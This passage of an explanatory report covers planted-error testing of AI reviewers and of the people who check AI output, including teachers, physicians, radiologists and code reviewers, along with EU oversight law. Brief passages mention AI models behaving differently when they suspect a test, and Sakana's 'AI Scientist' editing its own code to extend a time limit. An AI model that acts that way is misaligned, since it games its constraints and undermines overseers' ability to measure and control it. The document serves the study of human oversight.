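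Different systems also miss different errors. All of Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together caught 83%. But combining the systems' comments also means including all their false alarms.

### Planting an omission

The models quickly caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. One deletion removed a statistical step the analysis required, and another removed the explanation of how the researchers calculated their main measure.

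The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one case, Litvak cut the statements about registering the study in advance and reporting all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the most favorable.

The best system's 71% therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors Litvak settled on. The system would have scored much higher on the first set, and presumably lower on a set of only deletions.

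An omission is hard to find because no sentence looks wrong, so the reviewer has to know what should be there. It is also hard to score. Nguyen and colleagues count an error as caught only if the reviewer quotes the altered passage and explains the problem, but a reviewer can't quote a deleted sentence. A reviewer that always complains about missing details will also catch some deletions by luck.

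To guard against this, the tester can run the reviewer on the original paper too, and not count any complaint made about both versions. The tester should also check that the deleted information doesn't appear elsewhere in the paper.

### Counting false positives

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers in the run that caught 71 errors. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were correct. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, so part of their advantage may come from flagging more readily.

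Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 possible mistakes that their system had flagged in 60 published papers, and confirmed 263 of them (83%). Across 2,500 papers, the system flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper. If 83% of those were real, and the system caught real mistakes as readily as planted ones, the average paper contained about 6.5 mistakes, of which the system missed 2.6. However, all 60 papers had at least one flag that the system rated as potentially serious, so the 83% may not apply to the rest.

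Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each system on papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false, but this is a share of the flags raised, not a false alarm rate.

Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The researchers judged these flags with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which could have repeated Skepthical's mistakes and made Skepthical look more accurate than it was.

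### When models write and grade the test

To decide whether each comment matched a planted error, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed the reports by hand, while the other three studies relied mainly on AI models. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases. This is evidence of consistency, but the models could agree on a wrong answer, and a person checked the grading for only one paper.

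Random grading mistakes may not matter much. Suppose a grader wrongly credits a system with 5% of the errors it missed and overlooks 5% of those it caught. A system that caught 70 of 100 errors would score 68, and one that caught 30 would score 32. Mistakes that favor one system are a bigger problem. For example, a system that writes very long reviews gives the grader more chances to find an accidental match.

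Nguyen and colleagues also used one model to write the errors and another to filter them. They checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. If the same proportions held throughout, and the best system caught none of the invalid or ambiguous errors, its 72% detection rate would rise to about 87% for valid errors alone.

More seriously, models may write errors that other models can easily notice, as Nguyen and colleagues themselves point out. The filter could worsen this problem by discarding edits whose errors are too subtle for it to detect.

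An AI reviewer may also have access to the original paper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes a benchmark of automatically inserted contradictions, argues that online searches wouldn't directly reveal errors that exist only in the test copy. A system that found the original could still detect them by comparing the two versions. Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models at least couldn't remember them.

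### Reweighting by the miss rate

Litvak planted errors evenly across categories, whereas real papers probably contain far more of some kinds than others. Litvak suggests estimating the real mix by running the best reviewer, or all of them together, on real papers and scaling up the finds of each kind. If reviewers catch only 10% of planted errors of one kind, the real total of that kind would be ten times the number they find. (Litvak calls the multiplier the inverse of the false negative rate, but the example uses the inverse of the hit rate, which is the correct one.)

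This is the seeding estimate applied to each kind separately. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Found in real papers | Hit rate on planted errors | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 60 | 80% | 75 |
| Design flaws | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Missing disclosures | 0 | 0% | Unknown |

For the first two kinds, the reviewers found 70 of about 125 errors, a miss rate of 44%. For the third kind, missing disclosures, the calculation gives zero divided by zero. The overall miss rate is 53% if the papers have 25 missing disclosures and 81% if they have 250. The reviewers found the same 70 errors in either case, so the results can't show which rate is right. Litvak acknowledges that the method fails for errors no system can catch.

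The method is also unreliable for errors that reviewers catch only occasionally. If they catch one of ten planted errors of one kind, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 2% to 40%, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from 2.5 to more than 50. Litvak's 100 errors came from a list of 62 categories, fewer than two per category on average. The method multiplies false positives too. If half of the ten design flaws in the example were false alarms, the estimated total would fall from 50 to 25.

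Researchers need evidence from outside the paper to count errors of the kinds that nobody catches. They could count undisclosed measures by comparing a sample of papers with the studies' preregistered plans.

### Comparing people with AI

The best AI systems caught 60–81% of planted errors, and referees caught 25–34%. This gap doesn't measure a difference in ability, because their tasks differed. The referees were looking for methodological flaws in medical papers, while many of the errors planted for AI reviewers were altered equations, numbers or citations. Referees also had to judge whether a paper deserved publication, and could reasonably stop after finding a fatal flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote about 51 comments per paper in Litvak's test, far more than an editor would expect from a referee.

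Testing an AI system on the old *BMJ* papers wouldn't reliably show how it compares with human reviewers, because the journal published the altered papers online with descriptions of the errors, and a current model may have seen them in training. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same new papers, ask both to list every error, and have graders judge the comments without knowing who wrote them. It should also compare their false alarms.

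Human and AI reviewers may also be useful for different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 70 real papers and found that the humans and the AI systems mostly commented on different paragraphs. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about broad matters such as novelty. The AI systems wrote most of the comments about experiments, specific claims and mathematics. A planted-error test consisting only of wrong equations would not measure much of what the human reviewers contributed.

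Current AI models often suspect that they are being tested, and the effect on these scores is inferred rather than measured. A model that recognizes a planted error as part of a test might search the rest of the paper more carefully than it would in ordinary use, which would inflate its hit rate. The effect may be small when the instructions already ask for a thorough search. A tester could check by planting the same errors in papers that arrive through a journal's normal submission system, with the editor's agreement, and comparing the hit rates.

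## Planting errors in AI work to test the people who check it

Organizations that use AI often rely on people to check its work. Researchers can test these people by giving them AI output that contains a known error. In some experiments the researchers invent the error, and in others they use a mistake an AI system made. Some researchers also attribute the same error to either an AI or a colleague, to see whether the label changes how people respond.

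### Teachers and an unfair grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to regrade one student exercise each. The exercise had five answers, a list showing which were right, and an existing grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a version with four right answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw a version with one, for which it was 2. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to be told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system.

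They then measured the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off:

| Average distance from the fair grade | "Colleague" gave the 5 | "AI" gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First grade too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| First grade too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The researchers report that, for the harsh grade, the distance was 22% larger with the AI label after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics, and 14% larger in the unadjusted averages. By either figure, most of the error that teachers left in place under the AI label also remained when they thought the grade came from a colleague.

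The label made no significant difference for the lenient grade, but the 95% interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for the harsh grade.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. That explanation fits poorly with the teachers' ratings, which put the human grader's ability above the AI's in both cases. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

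Teachers had the list of right answers, so they could work out the fair grade by simple arithmetic. The experiment therefore tested their willingness to overrule a grade more than their ability to notice an error. None of the first grades were correct, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would have changed a fair grade.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

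The physicians who received only unaltered ChatGPT recommendations chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases. If the errors affected accuracy only on those three cases, accuracy on them was about 62%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

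The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from the good advice one group received rather than from harm done by the bad advice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that did include an unaided group. The researchers chose a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI solved it 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60.0% for those who also received an overview of how to prompt it.

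Another way to get a baseline is to record each person's answer before they see the AI's, and again after. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* did this with people reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time. In regular use, people might stop trusting an AI that was wrong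 this often, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday miss rates.

An AI can also raise a false alarm, which the reviewer then has to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without the AI's marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable either way. The study had only a few readers at each level of experience.

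### Radiologists who distrusted the AI

People don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was sometimes an AI and sometimes another radiologist. The errors were real rather than planted, and the researchers used biopsies and two years of follow-up to determine which women had cancer.

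After adjusting for whether the first reader was right, the researchers found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. They conclude that radiologists examine an AI's opinion more critically. But the AI and the humans made different errors, and some of the AI's were easy to dismiss. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses. The AI's errors may therefore have been easier to correct, whoever the radiologists thought had made them. The teacher experiment is a better test of the label's effect because the error was identical under both labels.

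Half of the time, the researchers told the second reader whether the first reader was human or AI. The share of readings in which the second reader corrected an error was 19.1% with this information and 13.6% without it. (Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI, is among the researchers' affiliations.)

Across all conditions, second readers caught only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, but corrected 193 of 394 false alarms. They found it harder to notice something nobody had marked than to dismiss a mark. A tester should therefore plant errors of both kinds, such as a false statement in an AI's report and an omission.

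### Programmers reviewing AI code

In 2024, OpenAI had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and found that its critic models caught more of the bugs than paid human reviewers did. Later studies have examined how programmers behave when they know code came from an AI.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) planted faults in four Python files averaging 77 lines and tracked reviewers' eyes as they read. Some participants saw selected passages labeled as AI-generated, and others saw the same passages unlabeled. The main result was that reviewers spent more time on labeled code but gave it the same scrutiny. Extra time is useful only if reviewers find more faults with it, so a tester should record both the time spent and the faults found.

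*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which programmers worked with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw at once that the AI's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it listed some the participant hadn't thought of.

These flaws arose naturally, which makes the study realistic but means it has no miss rate. Each participant's code could contain a different set of flaws, and nobody had a complete list. If the researchers had removed the same permission check from everyone's code, they could have counted how many people noticed.

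### Accuracy without checking

A reviewer can get a good score by trusting an AI that is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the freelancers knew only that it was right most of the time. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct before seeing GPT-4's choice, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research.

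Their final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% for a group that also received AI-written suggestions on what to research. They would have done slightly better by accepting every GPT-4 answer. On average, research increased their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, although by less than in its right ones. Several said they believed the AI because they had found nothing that contradicted it.

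The freelancers weren't experts, and specialists might have found the contradictory evidence. But the result shows why overall accuracy is a bad measure of checking. A reviewer who catches no errors can be as accurate as one who catches about half of them. Suppose 25 of 100 answers are wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything is right 75 times. A reviewer who rejects 12 or 13 of the wrong answers, along with about the same number of right ones, is also right about 75 times.

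Hit and false alarm rates separate the two. In a study of people judging tutors' feedback with AI help, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly count "over-reliance" (accepting a wrong suggestion) separately from "under-reliance" (rejecting a correct one). The first is a miss and the second is a false alarm, so the usual measures of sensitivity and response bias apply. Lijo traces the idea of treating a person who monitors a machine as a signal detector back at least to a 1985 paper by Sorkin and Woods.

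A reviewer may also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five sets of correct and flawed solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts marked where the flaws are or explained them, so a tester can separately score whether a reviewer rejected a flawed solution and whether they identified the actual flaw.

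Part of the programming set consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. A reviewer who checks only the verdict would accept them. The researchers mainly tested AI models, with a human clinician as the baseline for the medical set, but a tester could use the same two scores for human reviewers.

Even expert-made material needs checking before it can serve as a test. The experts considered only 222 of the 319 medical solutions reliable enough to use.

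### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

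Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers miss. An employer could train its staff, give them a button to override the system, and still not know whether they catch one error in ten or nine in ten. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores, so awareness was evidently not enough. The trial can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. A company could use planted errors to support a claim that its oversight is effective.

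Megalokonomou, one of the researchers in the teacher study, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that the effectiveness of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". But testing alone wouldn't make oversight work. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that overseers need knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it and time to intervene. If a reviewer lacks these, a high miss rate is a reason to change the job rather than blame the reviewer.

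### How much checking is worthwhile

Lijo offers a mathematical model of how long a sensible reviewer would spend checking AI drafts. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer who checks for *V* minutes has a chance of finding it of

s = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. A found error takes *R* minutes to fix, and a missed one costs *c* minutes later on. The total expected cost is

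V + q[sR + (1 − s)c]

Each extra minute of checking costs one minute and saves q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ. The reviewer should stop when the two are equal, which gives

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

At that point, the share of all drafts that go out with an error is qe^(−V/κ), which works out to q†. If *q* is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, and costs 600 if missed, so q† is about 0.85%:

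| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Errors missed | Drafts sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a sensible reviewer spends eight fewer minutes on each draft. The reviewer's miss rate rises from 8% to 42%, but about as many faulty drafts go out as before. A manager who saw the miss rate rise in a planted-error test might conclude that reviewers had become careless, although they had responded correctly to a better AI.

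Planting errors also changes how long reviewers should spend checking. Suppose 2% of drafts contain real errors and the tester plants errors in another 4%. If reviewers know the combined rate and consider every miss equally bad, they should check for almost ten minutes, and would miss 14% of errors. The tester would report a 14% miss rate, but without planting, reviewers would miss 42%.

Reviewers who trust the AI too much will check too little. If they believe it makes a tenth as many errors as it really does, and still check a little, then in the model they save about 12 minutes per draft but send out ten times as many errors. In the example, the later harm from those errors outweighs the time saved, for a net loss equivalent to about 33 minutes per draft.

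Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not on people. The reviewer checked 40 business briefs, each with nine figures from companies' financial filings, and 12 contained a planted wrong figure. It could look up the correct figures one line at a time. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each missed error.

No wrong figure got through when the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%. When they gave a false rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 briefs, and 9 briefs (22.5% of the total) went out with a wrong figure, a miss rate of 75%. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified helped little, and 7 briefs still went out with a wrong figure.

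Skipping the lookups made sense under those instructions, because checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes and, at an error rate of 3%, would save only 18 minutes on average. The reviewer corrected every planted error whose line it had looked up, so all its misses came from not checking. Human reviewers may not do this arithmetic, and they can look at an error without noticing it. But the experiment is a good reason to give them an accurate, up-to-date error rate for the AI they are checking.

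### Why reviewers may miss more of the AI's own errors

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 samples of code written by people and by three language models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more unused parts, leftover debugging code and serious security flaws. The human code had more problems that make a program hard to maintain. A tester who planted typical human bugs in AI code would therefore get the mix of errors wrong. A set of planted errors based on those three models could also go out of date quickly, because the mistakes that AI systems make can change with every new model.

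A newer model may hardly ever make the planted kind of error. Lijo also looked for natural errors in 140 briefs that the AI had drafted and found none. The miss rate on planted errors was still real, but by itself it gives almost no indication of how many faulty briefs would reach a client.

AI errors can also be unusually plausible. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* attributes a substantial share of bugs to hallucination, in which a model invents something, such as a function that doesn't exist. The invented function usually has a sensible name and appears in tidy code. In Mahmud's experiment with circuit designs, AI reviewers missed a language model's own mistakes about three times as often as they missed simple one-symbol changes. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty.

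Planted errors are often of more obvious kinds than real ones. Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and mix-ups of left and right in 200 radiology reports. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them and less senior doctors 80.0%. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a check of 800 routine reports that found 117 real errors, most often omissions. The researchers concede that the 127 errors planted for other parts of the study couldn't capture the variety of real errors. A high hit rate on misspellings and left-right mix-ups could therefore hide many missed omissions.

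A model can also repeat the same mistake throughout its work. Suppose an AI makes 70 errors in a month: 40 are unrelated, and 30 come from the same wrong assumption about time zones. Reviewers miss 25% of planted errors, each of a different kind, so they would miss about 10 of the 40 unrelated errors. If they know the time-zone rule, they may catch the other 30 and miss only 14% overall. If they don't, they may miss all 30, or 57% overall. The 25% miss rate on planted errors could be right as a long-run average and still be far off in any given month.

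Errors that a language model writes for the test may have a recognizable style, such as an overly helpful comment beside the faulty line. The tester can have the same model rewrite passages in error-free items too. Reviewers may still recognize a test item by its style, but they can't tell from the style whether it contains an error.

The hardest errors to plant are those the tester wouldn't recognize. If a company uses AI for work beyond its staff's expertise, its planted errors will cover only what the staff understand. It can hire outside experts, as Recchia and colleagues did for their law and surgery questions, or use old problems whose answers later became known.

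Some errors also aren't visible in the finished product. Passi and Singh describe how Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system that runs its own experiments, tried to edit its code to extend a time limit when it should have made the experiment faster. A reviewer who saw only the final result might not notice this. To test oversight of an AI agent, a tester would also have to plant errors in the record of what the agent did.

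### An outline program for a review team

Suppose eight engineers review 300 AI-written code changes a week, and about 10% of the changes contain a real error. Each week, the tester adds 12 changes with planted errors and 12 sound changes. Tests then make up about 7% of the team's reviews, and the share of changes with an error rises from 10% to 13%. After 13 weeks, the tester has results from 156 planted errors and 156 sound changes.

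The first source of planted errors should be AI-written bugs that passed the team's review and caused trouble later. The tester can recreate each one in a different part of the program, so that reviewers can't find it by remembering the fix. The next source is the current model's incorrect attempts at similar tasks, especially those that passed the automatic tests. People should then write the errors that these sources leave out, such as missing permission checks. For a team that reviews AI-written reports, suitable errors include figures from the wrong year, citations that don't support the claim, and missing warnings.

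As at the Houston forensic laboratory, the engineers should know that the program exists but not which items are tests. Keeping the tests secret is easier here because no police officer has to lend their name to a mock case. The tester can submit a planted change through the AI agent's usual account and label. If the team normally sees the AI's explanation of each change, the planted changes need explanations too.

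A planted bug must never reach customers. The tester should keep a list of planted bugs outside the program's code, and the software that merges changes should block every item on it, even if the reviewer approves it. A second person should be able to reach the list if the tester is away. The team should also keep other AI agents away from planted changes, because they might repair the error or copy it elsewhere. For reports, the team should send clients a clean copy that never contained the planted error.

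A review should count as a hit only if the engineer identifies the planted error, since a vague complaint could be luck. The tester should record false alarms on the sound items, the time spent on each review, and whether the engineer used an AI assistant. If most engineers use one, the score measures engineers and assistants together. That is the right measure if they normally work that way, as long as the assistant can't see the list of planted errors.

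If the engineers miss 39 of the 156 planted errors, their miss rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 32%. Each engineer has seen only about 20 planted errors, which is too few to support a decision about any individual engineer.

The tester also needs to check how often the engineers catch real errors, for example through a slow, independent second review of a random sample of changes. Suppose this review confirms 40 real errors and the engineers had caught 24 of them, a hit rate of 60%, compared with 75% for planted errors. With only 40 errors, the gap could be luck, but it would justify enlarging the sample and looking at what the 16 missed errors have in common.

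Different results call for different responses:

| Result | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Engineers miss mostly one kind of error | Add an automatic check or a specialist for that kind |
| They miss errors mainly in changes they reviewed quickly | Give them fewer changes or more time, and check that they know the AI's true error rate |
| They reject many sound changes | Give them better information about what each change should do |
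| They catch planted errors but miss many real ones | Replace the planted errors, and stop using their hit rate to estimate escapes |
| They catch all 156 planted errors | Treat the miss rate on errors of this kind as probably below 2%, and plant harder ones |

When the company adopts a new AI model, the tester should keep some of the old errors for comparison and collect new ones from the new model's mistakes. Until there are enough new errors, the tester has only the old hit rate, which measures how well the engineers catch the previous model's errors.
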